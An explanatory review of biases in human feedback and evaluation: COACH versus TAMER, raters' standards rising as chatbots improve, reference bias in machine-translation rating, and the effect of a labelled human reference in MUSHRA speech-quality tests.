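where f is the trainer's feedback, α is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy alone.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. Convergence still holds if the trainer subtracts a different quantity from Q, as long as it is the same for every action in that situation. The actions' probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot all rise together, and a constant added to every action's feedback cancels out on average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH converges under advantage feedback. Arumugam,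 Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to neural networks and used it to teach an agent tasks in the video game Minecraft within 10 to 15 minutes.

An older algorithm, TAMER, treats feedback as a fixed property of the action. It learns to predict the rating each action will get and usually picks the one with the highest predicted rating. This goes wrong when trainers praise an action less over time. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it one reward for this, and it then drove forward.

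For example, suppose the robot's predicted rating is 10 for staying and 6 for driving forward, and each new rating for an action moves its prediction halfway towards that rating. A reward of +1 for staying lowers its prediction to 5.5, below the 6 for driving forward. Under COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely.

In simulations where the ratings came from the advantage function, COACH learned best, and 29% of TAMER's runs failed to improve within 100 attempts. When the ratings depended only on the action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Each algorithm suits the kind of trainer its designers had in mind, so the simulations can't show how people actually train. The successful robot demonstrations can't show this either, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately reduced the praise over time.

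### Where the model misses its own data

If participants had rated the dog's step by its advantage, they would have praised the formerly bad dog, neither praised nor punished the dog that had always taken the detour, and punished the formerly good dog. They did praise the formerly bad dog, but they gave the dog that had always taken the detour −18.3, the lowest rating of the three.

Participants probably judged the dog against the fastest route, which they wanted it to take, as well as against its earlier behaviour. The detour was still slower than that route on the third trip. This doesn't necessarily harm COACH. The value of the best route is the same whichever action the dog takes, so a trainer who subtracts it, or a mixture of it and V, still satisfies the condition for convergence. However, a zero rating can't safely be read as "no change from before".

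If trainers judged the dogs against both the goal and their past behaviour, they would still have rated the formerly good dog lowest, since it had got worse and missed the goal. Its mean rating was instead 7.5 points higher than that of the dog that repeated itself. With around 20 people per group, that gap is about one standard error, so the experiment could easily have missed a real penalty for getting worse, but it doesn't support loss aversion either.

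Participants may also have been responding to whether the dog seemed to listen. They had a reason to punish harder if the dog repeated a detour they had already punished on two trips, and a reason to reward obedience if it stopped walking over the green after a scolding. Either reaction could change the rating without changing how good the step looked. The researchers had also told participants how good the dog used to be, which may have prompted them to think about its progress. Someone rating a batch of chatbot answers with no history has less reason to think about progress.

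A longer experiment fits a purely relative model even less well. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), people gave written instructions to an agent in a card-collecting game and praised or criticised its actions as it moved. Over 11 rounds of retraining on this feedback, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%.

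Since V is the average of Q under the current policy, the average advantage of the agent's own actions is zero in every round, however good the agent becomes. But the share of actions that users praised rose from 44.9% in the first round to 60.3% in the last, and the share they criticised fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. Users gave more positive feedback as the agent improved, as they would if they judged it mainly by whether it did what they asked. Their standards may still have risen somewhat, since users with fixed standards might have praised the final agent even more.

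### When a language model improves between rounds

Developers who collect ratings of a language model, train it on them and then collect more are in much the same position as the dog's trainers. Suppose a rater's score is

score = q − w × V

where q is the quality of the answer, V is the average quality of the model's answers in that round, and w is how closely the rater's standards follow the model. At w = 0 the rater has a fixed standard, and at w = 1 the rater judges only improvement. Take an early answer of quality 6, from a round in which the average was 4, and a later answer of quality 7, from a round in which the average was 8. With w = 1, the early answer scores +2 and the later one −1. The scores come out in the wrong order for any w above 0.25, because the average rose by four points and the answer by only one. A reward model trained on both rounds would then learn to prefer the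 worse answer.

There is little evidence on how the same raters score one language model as it improves. The best available evidence covers many models and comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

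For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The trend remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared in the periods between changes to the website.

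Changes in who voted can't fully explain the trend, because individual voters also became harsher. Voters seen over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, although Chen and colleagues could identify them only by network address. Newcomers' first votes on a given pair were also more likely to be "both are bad" the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month, so they seem to have formed their standards before arriving. The strength of the models in a voter's previous comparison had no such effect, which counts against a short-lived contrast effect.

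Votes for one model over the other were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of these votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. This pattern can arise if voters reject both answers when even the better one falls below some threshold, and otherwise pick the better one. Raising the threshold produces more rejections without changing which answer is better.

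However, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level during 2023, when there were fewer votes, and only partly recovered. The share is also an average over many pairs, so opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out.

Better models may well have raised people's standards. But the average quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line with time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed over those months. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws rather than less willing to tolerate them.

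A smaller study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), found no clear rise in standards. In it, 63 researchers rated research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared unchanged in both waves. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which suggests more lenient scoring, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so standards may not have changed at all.

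Zhang and colleagues also used the first wave of ratings to choose better AI-generated ideas for the second wave. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the gain disappeared once the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. They conclude that tuning to one set of ratings brings only temporary gains. The data are too noisy to support this firmly, because a single repeated idea is a poor measure of how one person's standards have changed. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings.

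A language-model judge has no memory of earlier rounds unless someone supplies it, but the other answers it grades at the same time might set its standard instead. In tests of a Tamil language model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that the same version of the model scored 38.0, 36.7 and 34.3 when the judge graded it alongside three different sets of competitors. This is weak evidence that the competitors mattered, because the judge's grades also varied when the replies stayed the same. It graded identical replies to another set of 100 prompts four times and rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable.

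### Keeping rounds comparable

Asking raters which of two answers is better removes the simplest version of the problem. If both answers come up in the same round, the rater subtracts the same w × V from each, so the difference between the scores equals the difference in quality. Developers who train on pairwise comparisons are therefore less exposed to the problem than those who train on marks out of ten or labels such as "acceptable".

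The model's earlier behaviour may not affect raters' judgements of two new answers equally. If raters have grown used to a model that is accurate but unclear, loss aversion could make them favour the more accurate of the two, much as an old job affected the choice between two new ones. Comparing answers only within each round also can't show whether later answers are better than earlier ones, however many comparisons raters make, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Developers need some pairs that mix answers from different rounds, or another link between rounds, such as a reference answer whose score is fixed at zero.

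For ratings of single answers, developers can include some of the same answers in every round. If the average score of those answers falls from 6.0 to 5.2, they can add 0.8 to the other scores from the later round. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on 18 fixed models. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a clear upward trend and one had a downward trend, so a single correction doesn't suit every model equally well.

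When people interact with a model instead of rating saved answers, researchers can use a similar control by redeploying the old model alongside the new one. In the card game, the original agent's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.4% when researchers redeployed it at the end, so about a fifth of the apparent improvement came from users who had learned to work with it. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), which used a game about describing abstract shapes, the original model succeeded 31% of the time at the start and 33% at the end, while the trained model reached 82%. Both controls measure task success, so comparing users' ratings of the old model at the start and the end would test more directly for rising standards.

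Developers won't always want to correct for rising standards. As Chen and colleagues point out, people's needs may really have grown, so an answer that satisfied them in 2023 may no longer be good enough. Developers need the corrected scores to tell whether this year's model is better than last year's, but the raw scores to tell whether users are satisfied today.

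## Raters who see a human translation beside the machine's

Showing raters a gold answer beside the outputs may change what they reward. Researchers have studied this most closely in machine translation, where the gold answer is a *reference translation*, a person's translation of the same text. When the original is in Chinese, for example, a rater who reads only English can compare the machine's English with the reference translation, so evaluators can recruit from a much larger pool of people.

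Unlike most AI tasks, translation also lets researchers compare ratings made with and without a gold answer, because bilingual raters can judge an output against the original text.

### Four human translations of the same sentences

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 25 people rate the same 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Four teams of professional translators had each translated the same sentences. Twenty native English speakers formed four groups of five, and each group saw a different team's translation beside the machine's. They rated how much of the human translation's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 ("None") to 5 ("All"). The other five raters knew both languages and saw the Chinese sentence instead of a human translation.

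The researchers picked sentences from a set of 919, choosing those whose machine translations resembled some of the human versions much more than others. This makes reference bias easier to detect, but probably also larger than it would be in an ordinary test with typical sentences.

In one case, the machine wrote "But all this is beyond the control of you."

| Reference translation | Average score for this sentence | Group's average for all 100 | Difference |
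|---|---|---|---|
| "But all this is beyond your control." | 3.4 | 1.98 | +1.42 |
| "However, you cannot choose yourself." | 2.0 | 2.34 | −0.34 |
| "However, not everything is up to you to decide." | 2.0 | 2.56 | −0.56 |
| "But you can't choose that." | 2.8 | 2.74 | +0.06 |

The first group was the harshest overall but gave this sentence its highest score. The reference translation they saw was almost identical to the machine's, so the high score is consistent with reference bias. However, the third group's reference differs from the machine's translation in meaning as well as wording, because "not everything is up to you" allows that some things are. A careful rater who follows the instructions should mark the machine's translation down for that difference, even though it is closer to the Chinese. A reference can therefore mislead even raters who ignore its wording.

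Across all 100 sentences, pairs of raters who shared a reference translation had an average kappa of 0.197, compared with 0.163 for pairs who had different ones. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference translation strongly biased raters. Agreement was low in both groups, and bilingual raters agreed nearly as often (0.190) as those who shared a reference, so sharing one did little to make the scores more consistent.

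The kappas and group averages cannot show whether a different reference translation would change which output wins. If one reference led its group to score every output one point lower, the group's average and its agreement with other groups would both fall, but the outputs would stay in the same order.

The group averages also weren't higher when the machine translations more closely resembled the reference translation. BLEU, a widely used automatic metric, measures how many short sequences of words an output shares with a reference translation. On a scale of 0 to 100, the machine translations scored 10.6 against the fourth team's versions and 16.5 against the first team's. But the raters who saw the fourth team's versions gave the highest average, and those who saw the first team's gave the lowest. If raters mainly rewarded shared wording, the first team's group should have given the higher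 average.

### Correcting the statistics

In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same ratings. The original conclusion depended on the confidence intervals for the two kappas not overlapping. Bootstrapping such an interval usually means drawing many random samples from the data, each as large as the data and with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the result varies. Fomicheva and Specia's code drew only 50 samples of 20 rater pairs each, without repeats, and set limits that covered too little of the distribution. When Ma and colleagues corrected these errors, the intervals overlapped.

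The evidence that the two kappas differ is weak. Their intervals overlap, and even the corrected intervals may be too narrow, because the 190 pairs come from only 20 raters, each of whom appears in 19 pairs. The overlap doesn't prove that the kappas are equal, though, since a difference can be statistically significant even when the intervals overlap.

Ma and colleagues also argued that ordinary inconsistency between raters could explain some or all of the gap between the group averages. The highest and lowest averages were 0.76 apart, but five raters who shared a reference translation differed from one another by as much as 0.97.

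This compares single raters with averages of five raters, which vary less than half as much. If the raters in every group differed as much as those five did, the highest and lowest of four group averages would typically differ by about 0.4 by chance. They actually differed by nearly twice that. The reference translations may well have made some groups harsher than others. But Fomicheva and Specia don't report assigning raters to groups at random, so harsher raters may have ended up together for some other reason.

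### Scoring an output against its own correction

To test for reference bias, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) proposed, in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, replacing the reference translation with a corrected version of the machine's output. A correction should differ from the output only where the output is wrong, so raters shouldn't penalise the machine for choosing different words. They argued against the more obvious test, comparing ordinary ratings with those of bilingual raters who see the original text, because bilingual raters' language skills vary, which could introduce another bias.

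Ma and colleagues used this method on the same 100 Chinese sentences and on 70 translations from English into Spanish. Professional translators corrected each output, seeing only the original and the output. Workers on Mechanical Turk then scored the outputs from 0 to 100, once beside the reference translation and once beside the correction. Each output's average included at least 15 scores.

If raters are biased toward the reference translation's wording, a correct machine translation that is worded differently should score badly beside the reference and well beside its own correction. Very few outputs showed this pattern, and nearly all of those were borderline. The correlations also suggest little bias.

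| Translations | Human scores beside the reference translation and beside the correction | BLEU scores and human scores beside the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from Chinese to English | 0.885 | 0.399 |
| 70 from English to Spanish | 0.854 | 0.588 |

BLEU often penalises good translations for unexpected wording. The human scores changed much less than BLEU scores when the baseline changed, so the raters weren't simply counting shared words.

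Each language pair had one clear exception, in which a good machine translation lost marks because of the human reference. In the Chinese set, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as a simple man, and the human translated it as a sincere one. Both are acceptable, but the machine's version scored poorly beside the human's. Ma and colleagues reasonably say that one such case in each set isn't evidence of strong reference bias.

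The test assumes that the correction is a neutral baseline, but the correctors had read the machine's output first and may have been anchored to it. *Post-editese* (2019) describes translators as primed by the machine output they correct, and predicts that some of its characteristics will survive in the corrected text. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators' corrections tended to be worse when the system's output was worse, though a second group, of language-technology experts, produced good corrections even from the weakest system. Graham and colleagues found an ungrammatical Spanish output that a corrector had left unchanged in the collection from which Ma and colleagues took their Spanish sentences. Missed errors like this also matter to developers who use corrections as training data.

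If a corrector missed an error, however, reference bias would look more common than it is. The output would score well against its faulty correction but worse against a sound reference translation. On a chart of the two scores, it would look the same as a good translation unfairly marked down because of the reference. Ma and colleagues found hardly any cases with this pattern, so anchored correctors probably don't explain their result.

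More seriously, the test can easily miss a modest bias. A correlation of 0.885 leaves about 22% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. Much of this may be noise, but some could come from the reference translation. High correlations are also easier to get when some outputs are much worse than others. Raters might reliably separate good translations from bad ones yet still favour whichever of two good ones sounds more like the reference. Ma and colleagues didn't test this, because they had only one output per sentence.

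*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes Ma and colleagues as extending Fomicheva and Specia's finding, but Ma and colleagues reported no significant evidence of reference bias.

### A larger test with the original text

Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, compared reference-based ratings with source-based ratings, a comparison Graham and colleagues had avoided, and did so on a much larger scale. They used nine systems' translations of 603 TED talk sentences, from Dutch into German and from Romanian into Italian. Bilingual linguists scored the outputs beside the original text and beside a reference translation. Professional translators also corrected every output using the original text, which gave nine corrected versions of each sentence.

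To measure the errors in each output, the researchers then counted the edits needed to turn it into the closest of the nine corrections. They also counted the edits needed to turn it into the reference translation, which reflects differences in wording as well as errors. The table shows how strongly each count was associated with lower ratings.

| Edits needed to reach | Dutch–German, rated beside the original | Dutch–German, rated beside the reference translation | Romanian–Italian, rated beside the original | Romanian–Italian, rated beside the reference translation |
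|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closest correction | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| The reference translation | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

When raters could see the reference translation, their ratings depended less on how much correction an output needed and more on how much it differed from that translation. Bentivogli and colleagues concluded that reference bias affects human ratings as well as automatic metrics.

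The correctors and the raters worked from the same original text, which could explain some of the difference in the first row. But it can't easily explain the second row, where the association nearly doubles in Dutch–German and rises by two-thirds in Romanian–Italian. As in the "beyond your control" example, the raters may have followed the reference translation's meaning, including its mistakes, more than its wording.

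These results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues. Raters can judge meaning far better than BLEU does and still be influenced somewhat by the gold answer. But Bentivogli and colleagues didn't compare how the two kinds of rating ranked the nine systems, so their study doesn't show that the influence was enough to change which system came first.

### When the gold answer isn't the best answer

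In 2016, evaluators could usually assume that a professional's translation was better than a machine's. That assumption is now much less safe. In the annual competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), experts mark errors in the reference translations the same way they mark errors in each system's translations. Kim and colleagues compiled the results for 2022 to 2024.

A reference translation came first in five of six language pairs in the first two years, but in none of the three in 2024. The two English–German references came sixth and ninth out of 19 entries, the English–Spanish reference came eighth out of 15, and the Japanese–Chinese reference came second out of 15.

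Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Many of these errors were minor. The texts, annotators and guidelines varied, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and a higher one doesn't necessarily mean the translators were worse.

Reference bias becomes a bigger problem as machine translation improves. When the reference translation contains a mistake, a system that copies it can score higher than one that avoids it. If raters score an output by how much of the reference's meaning it expresses, an output that is better than the reference can't score higher than one that matches it.

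Scoring against a human translation may have produced a wrong result in the 2019 competition. In the German–English contest, the ratings of the best machine system and a human translator weren't significantly different, which led to a claim that machines had reached human parity. Raters had scored both against a second human translation, which served as the gold answer. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) found that the machine's output was much more similar to this gold answer, with a BLEU score of 35.9 compared with 21.9 for the competing human's translation.

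Toral then asked two professional translators and one non-translator to compare all three versions of 317 sentences, with the German text in view. The translators had no significant preference between the machine translation and the gold answer. They preferred the competing human translation to the machine's in 325 of the 544 comparisons that weren't ties. They also preferred it to the gold answer, which the organisers had used as the reference for judging it.

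Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have contributed to the claim of parity. But the new evaluation also used different raters and gave them more of the surrounding text. The original raters were crowd workers and translation researchers, and the non-translator in Toral's evaluation strongly preferred the machine to both human versions. The change of raters could therefore explain much of the difference in results. Toral also rejected a claim of parity for English–Russian, where the original raters hadn't seen a reference translation.

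### Swapping the gold answer

The most direct way to measure a gold answer's effect is to change the gold answer while keeping the outputs fixed. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, did this for a task in which people marked names, phone numbers and other personal information in customer-service messages. They treated two annotators' labels as the competing outputs. One gold answer was the labels that the benchmark's makers had released as correct, and the other came from an expert who had relabelled 2,628 of the messages.

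The scores are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of an annotator's labels that match the gold answer with the share of the gold answer's labels that the annotator found.

| | Shipped gold answer | Expert's gold answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

A's clear lead became a tie. In Hindi, A went from leading by 3.97 points to trailing by 1.30, although that deficit could be due to chance.

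A software default caused much of the problem. When the annotators disagreed and nobody reviewed their labels, the software almost always kept A's, so the released gold answer was partly a copy of A's work. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found no lead for A in the 135 messages where the gold answer matched neither annotator, but that sample is too small to rule out a lead.

This study shows how a gold answer can favour a competitor that helped to produce it, but not how people react to a gold answer, because no human rater judged the outputs. The same bias can arise in translation. *Detecting Post-Edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (Kloudová, Bojar and Popel, 2021) reports concrete signs that a reference translation was itself corrected machine output, including errors carried over from the machine. Such a reference could favour the system it came from, or similar systems,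 even if every rater is careful.

A poor reference translation doesn't necessarily change how systems rank. Kim and colleagues damaged reference translations in seven ways and used five automatic metrics to rank nine translation systems against them. Five kinds of damage each reversed at most two of the 36 pairs of systems. Replacing a reference translation with one in the wrong language reversed up to four pairs, and swapping the names in it reversed up to eight.

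The result for names is hard to interpret. After the swap, the outputs scored 43 points higher on a 100-point measure of character overlap with the reference translations. Wrong names alone shouldn't make two texts so much more alike, so the altered translations probably differed from the originals in other ways.

A more accurate reference translation doesn't guarantee a more accurate ranking. For *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) asked linguists to paraphrase the English–German reference translations from the 2019 competition as heavily as they could. Human raters gave the originals 85.3 out of 100 for accuracy and the paraphrases 81.8. Yet the BLEU ranking of 22 systems was closer to the human ranking when the paraphrases replaced the originals as references. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, rose from 0.72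 to 0.79, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly eight more of the 231 pairs of systems.

Freitag and colleagues attribute this to ordinary human translations, which often follow the word order of the original, as machine translations do. Comparing outputs with an ordinary reference therefore favors systems that also follow that word order. Human raters are less sensitive to wording than BLEU is, so paraphrased references might help them less.

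Another option is to give the rater both the original text and a reference translation, but the reference may still dominate. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested COMET, an automatic metric that uses both. For good translations with an average score of 0.88, they replaced either the original or the reference with an unrelated text. An unrelated original lowered the score by only 0.04, but an unrelated reference lowered it by 0.44, even though the output was still a good translation of the original. Two newer metrics were more balanced, and in these the reference had about 1.5 and 1.3 times as much effect as the original.

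Human raters might also rely on whichever text is easier to use. Ma and colleagues expected crowd workers to ignore the original text, or use it inconsistently, if they could see a reference translation. They also warned that judging from the original alone would be much harder and slower for workers.

A reference translation can reduce other biases too. In *Penalizing Length* (2025), automatic metrics that used one showed less length bias than those that used only the original text, perhaps because the reference indicates how long a good translation should be. Gain and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which reference translations consistently improved language models' evaluations, while the original text sometimes didn't help or made the evaluations worse.

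Evaluators whose raters can't read the original therefore have good reason to keep using gold answers. But they should check that no competitor helped write them, and have a second translator produce an independent set for at least part of the test. If one system leads with the first set but not the second, the evaluators need bilingual raters to decide whether it was better.

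## Listeners who are told which recording is human

Listeners can judge speech in their own language without a reference, unlike translation raters who can't read the original text. Researchers can therefore keep the human recording in the test but stop telling listeners which one it is, which separates the effect of hearing the recording from the effect of being told it is human.

### The parts of a MUSHRA test

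Researchers often use MUSHRA, the listening test introduced earlier, to compare systems that read text aloud. On each page, listeners play a recording labelled as the reference and then rate a shuffled set of unlabelled samples from 0 ("Bad") to 100 ("Excellent"). The set contains each system's version of the same sentence, an exact copy of the reference, and one or more calibration samples, which the researchers have deliberately degraded.

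The labelled reference gives every listener the same example of top quality. Listeners who are paying attention should give the hidden copy of the reference nearly full marks, so their ratings of it serve as a check. Calibration samples help keep ratings at the lower end of the scale consistent by letting listeners compare the systems with familiar levels of poor quality. Listeners can switch freely between samples, which helps them notice small differences between systems that all sound unlike the reference.

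This design suits codecs, programs that compress audio and then reconstruct it. A codec can do no better than return the original, so ITU defines basic audio quality by any difference listeners detect from the reference. Its example instructions require listeners to give at least one sample a score of 100, because the reference is among the samples. ITU also intended the test for systems of medium quality, which should ideally score between 20 and 80.

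Synthetic speech fits these assumptions poorly. A speech system starts from a sentence, which can be read aloud well in many ways. Developers also increasingly report that their systems match people. Of the 13 systems in *TTSDS2* (2025) with published papers, seven had reported ratings no more than 0.05 points below those of human recordings.

### Removing the label

Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, collected 246,000 ratings from 492 native speakers of Hindi and Tamil. They tested three speech systems on 100 sentences in each language. In the standard test, 113 Hindi and 100 Tamil listeners heard a labelled human recording and were told to use it "to understand high quality". Another 102 Hindi and 97 Tamil listeners rated the same kinds of sample, including the human recording, without a labelled reference.

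| Average score | Hindi, labelled | Hindi, unlabelled | Tamil, labelled | Tamil, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 84.18 | 76.39 | 85.22 | 78.69 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 66.74 | 68.09 | 71.38 | 76.64 |
| VITS | 67.65 | 68.75 | 65.66 | 68.52 |
| FastSpeech 2 | 64.17 | 61.99 | 64.98 | 66.77 |
| Calibration sample | 70.81 | 71.83 | 20.08 | 21.94 |

Without the label, the human recording's lead over the best system shrank from 13.8 points to 2.1 in Tamil, and from 16.5 to 7.6 in Hindi.

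Blind pairwise comparisons suggest that the original leads were too large. Fifteen listeners in each language compared each system with the human recording on a scale from −3 to 3. Tamil listeners slightly preferred StyleTTS 2, by 0.24 points, and chose it in 54% of comparisons, against 41% for the human recording. Hindi listeners preferred the human recording to VITS by only 0.10 points.

Varadhan and colleagues' explanation is "reference-matching bias", in which listeners mark a system down for sounding different from the reference even if it sounds just as good, similar to reference bias in translation. This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because removing the label should then mainly have raised the systems' scores. In Hindi, the human recording's score fell by 7.8 points, while the best system's rose by only 1.1. In Tamil, the human recording's score fell by 6.5 points and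 the best system's rose by 5.3.

Much of the original lead therefore seems to come from the recording's status as the reference. A listener who recognises the hidden copy knows that it is supposed to be excellent, and can give it a high score without deciding how good it sounds. An average of 84 or 85 for a labelled recording partly measures whether listeners accepted the label.

Some listeners also seem to reward resemblance. In a survey after the test, 55% of 89 participants said they preferred one of two systems because it was closer to the reference. Varadhan and colleagues describe another 18% as preferring the system that deviated from it, but the answer those people chose also gave closeness to the reference as the reason. The question offered few other reasons, so it may exaggerate how often listeners think this way.

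An extended version of the Hindi test complicates this comparison. Varadhan and colleagues added a fourth system and played VITS twice. The human recording averaged 76.39, exactly as in the unlabelled test, although the paper describes the extended test as building on the standard, labelled one. The matching score could be a copying error. If both figures are right, adding two samples lowered the human recording's score as much as removing its label did.

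VITS ranked first in Hindi and StyleTTS 2 in Tamil whether or not the human recording was labeled, and the order of the other systems didn't change either. The human recording also kept its lead, though only narrowly in Tamil. A system beat it only in the blind pairs, which used different listeners and a different question format, so the label may not be the only reason for the reversal.

The label also did little to make the scores more consistent. The standard deviation of the scores, averaged over the five samples, was 20.3 with the label and 21.0 without it in Hindi, and 17.8 in both cases in Tamil. For the human recording alone, the standard deviation was higher without the label, rising from 15.5 to 18.1 in Hindi and from 16.0 to 17.3 in Tamil. These figures combine disagreement between listeners with differences between sentences, so they are only a rough guide to reliability.

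Removing a reference entirely may make listeners less consistent than removing only its label would. Biswas (2024) asked a researchers' mailing list about this in *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference*, and Hannes Helmholz replied that his listeners had been more inconsistent without a reference than in earlier MUSHRA tests. However, they also had the harder task of judging the overall quality of three-dimensional sound. For tests with no suitable reference, ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) recommends using about 20 or more experienced listeners and repeating some samples to check that each listener scores them similarly.

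Whether a system beats a human recording in a blind test also depends on the recording. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked listeners whether speech came from a person or a machine. Systems that had seemed equal to humans in pairwise comparisons often failed this test. The researchers warn that a monotonous human recording is easy to beat, so a system can win the comparison and still sound artificial.

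### Discarding listeners who mark the human down

Under the ITU's rules, researchers should discard all ratings from anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the test items. This is reasonable for codec tests, because such a listener has repeatedly heard large differences between two identical recordings. In a speech test, the same low score could come from someone who recognised the human recording and found it dull. Even with the label, the human recording averaged less than 90 in both Hindi and Tamil, so the rule would probably remove many listeners.

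Suppose one listener gives 80 to both the human recording and a system's output, while another gives the human recording 100 because it is the reference and the system 70 because it sounds different. The human leads by 15 points on average. If the researchers discard listeners who score the reference below 90, they remove the first listener, who judged the two recordings equal. The lead then doubles to 30 and comes entirely from the listener who was matching samples to the reference.

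Varadhan and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs on their Hindi ratings. As they raised the cut-off, the human recording's average rose because they were removing the listeners who had scored it lowest. The systems' averages fell, though their ranking didn't change. If the rule had mainly removed listeners who were harsh about everything, the systems' averages should have risen too. The result fits reference bias, although the remaining listeners may also have been better at hearing the systems' faults.

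Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule in *SwitchCodec*, dropping the ratings of anyone who gave the hidden reference less than 90 or preferred another sample to it. This is defensible for the codecs they were testing, but in a test of synthetic speech it would prevent any system from beating the human recording, however many listeners preferred the system.

Instructions can determine the reference's score even if researchers exclude no listeners. Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026), in *Ready to Speak*, adapted MUSHRA to test whether language models write answers that sound natural when read aloud. They used one synthetic voice throughout and told listeners that the reference was the "gold" answer and that its hidden copy should score near 100. The hidden copy averaged 94.7 across 14 listeners, compared with 68.3 for the best system.

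As Thonet and colleagues say, the high score confirms that listeners used the scale as intended. But it is weak evidence of how much better the gold answers sounded. On an automatic measure that penalises symbols, abbreviations and other text awkward to read aloud, the gold answers scored 4.84 out of 5 and the best system 4.65. Listeners gave the other two systems 55.9 and 51.4. The differences between the three systems' listener scores are easier to interpret because none of the systems was labelled "gold".

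### How the other samples affect a score

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale even when every sample is good, which audio researchers call *range-equalising bias*. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this bias with recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech systems, which listeners had already rated on a five-point scale. They then ran four new tests, each using roughly the better half of the sources from the previous test. The last test had only 11 sources, five of them human speakers.

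In the original test, none of those 11 systems received a rating of 1. When listeners heard only the 11, they gave many 1s, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. The new ranking correlated only weakly with the original one (rank correlation 0.31).

The new ranking may well have been the better one. The original test found only two statistically significant differences between pairs of the 11 systems. The final test found 25, including both of those. In the original test, poor systems had apparently taken up so much of the scale that listeners had little room left to separate the good ones.

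Calibration samples should reduce this bias because they keep part of the quality range the same from test to test, but they don't eliminate it. Cooper and Yamagishi cite earlier MUSHRA experiments in which a sample's score depended on how many good and bad samples accompanied it, even though the calibration samples stayed the same.

The choice of calibration sample could also matter. For Hindi, Varadhan and colleagues made the sample by reducing the human recording's sampling rate to 3.5 kHz and then raising it again. This added audible flaws but preserved the speaker's natural rhythm and intonation, and the sample outscored every system. For Tamil, they flattened the pitch of StyleTTS 2's output, slowed it down and added mispronunciations, and a fifth of the samples also had skipped and repeated words. These samples scored about 20, but the best system still trailed the labelled human recording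 by 14 points.

The researchers concluded that a good calibration sample unfairly lowers the systems' scores and that a poor one has no apparent effect. Their data can't establish either claim, because each sample was used in only one language, and the voices and listeners differed between languages. They would have needed to try both samples in the same language, and ideally to run a test without a calibration sample.

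Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, made a cleaner comparison by testing the same four codecs twice, with the same reference but a better calibration sample the second time. The better sample lowered the codecs' scores and widened the gaps between the weaker ones, which supports the first half of Varadhan and colleagues' conclusion.

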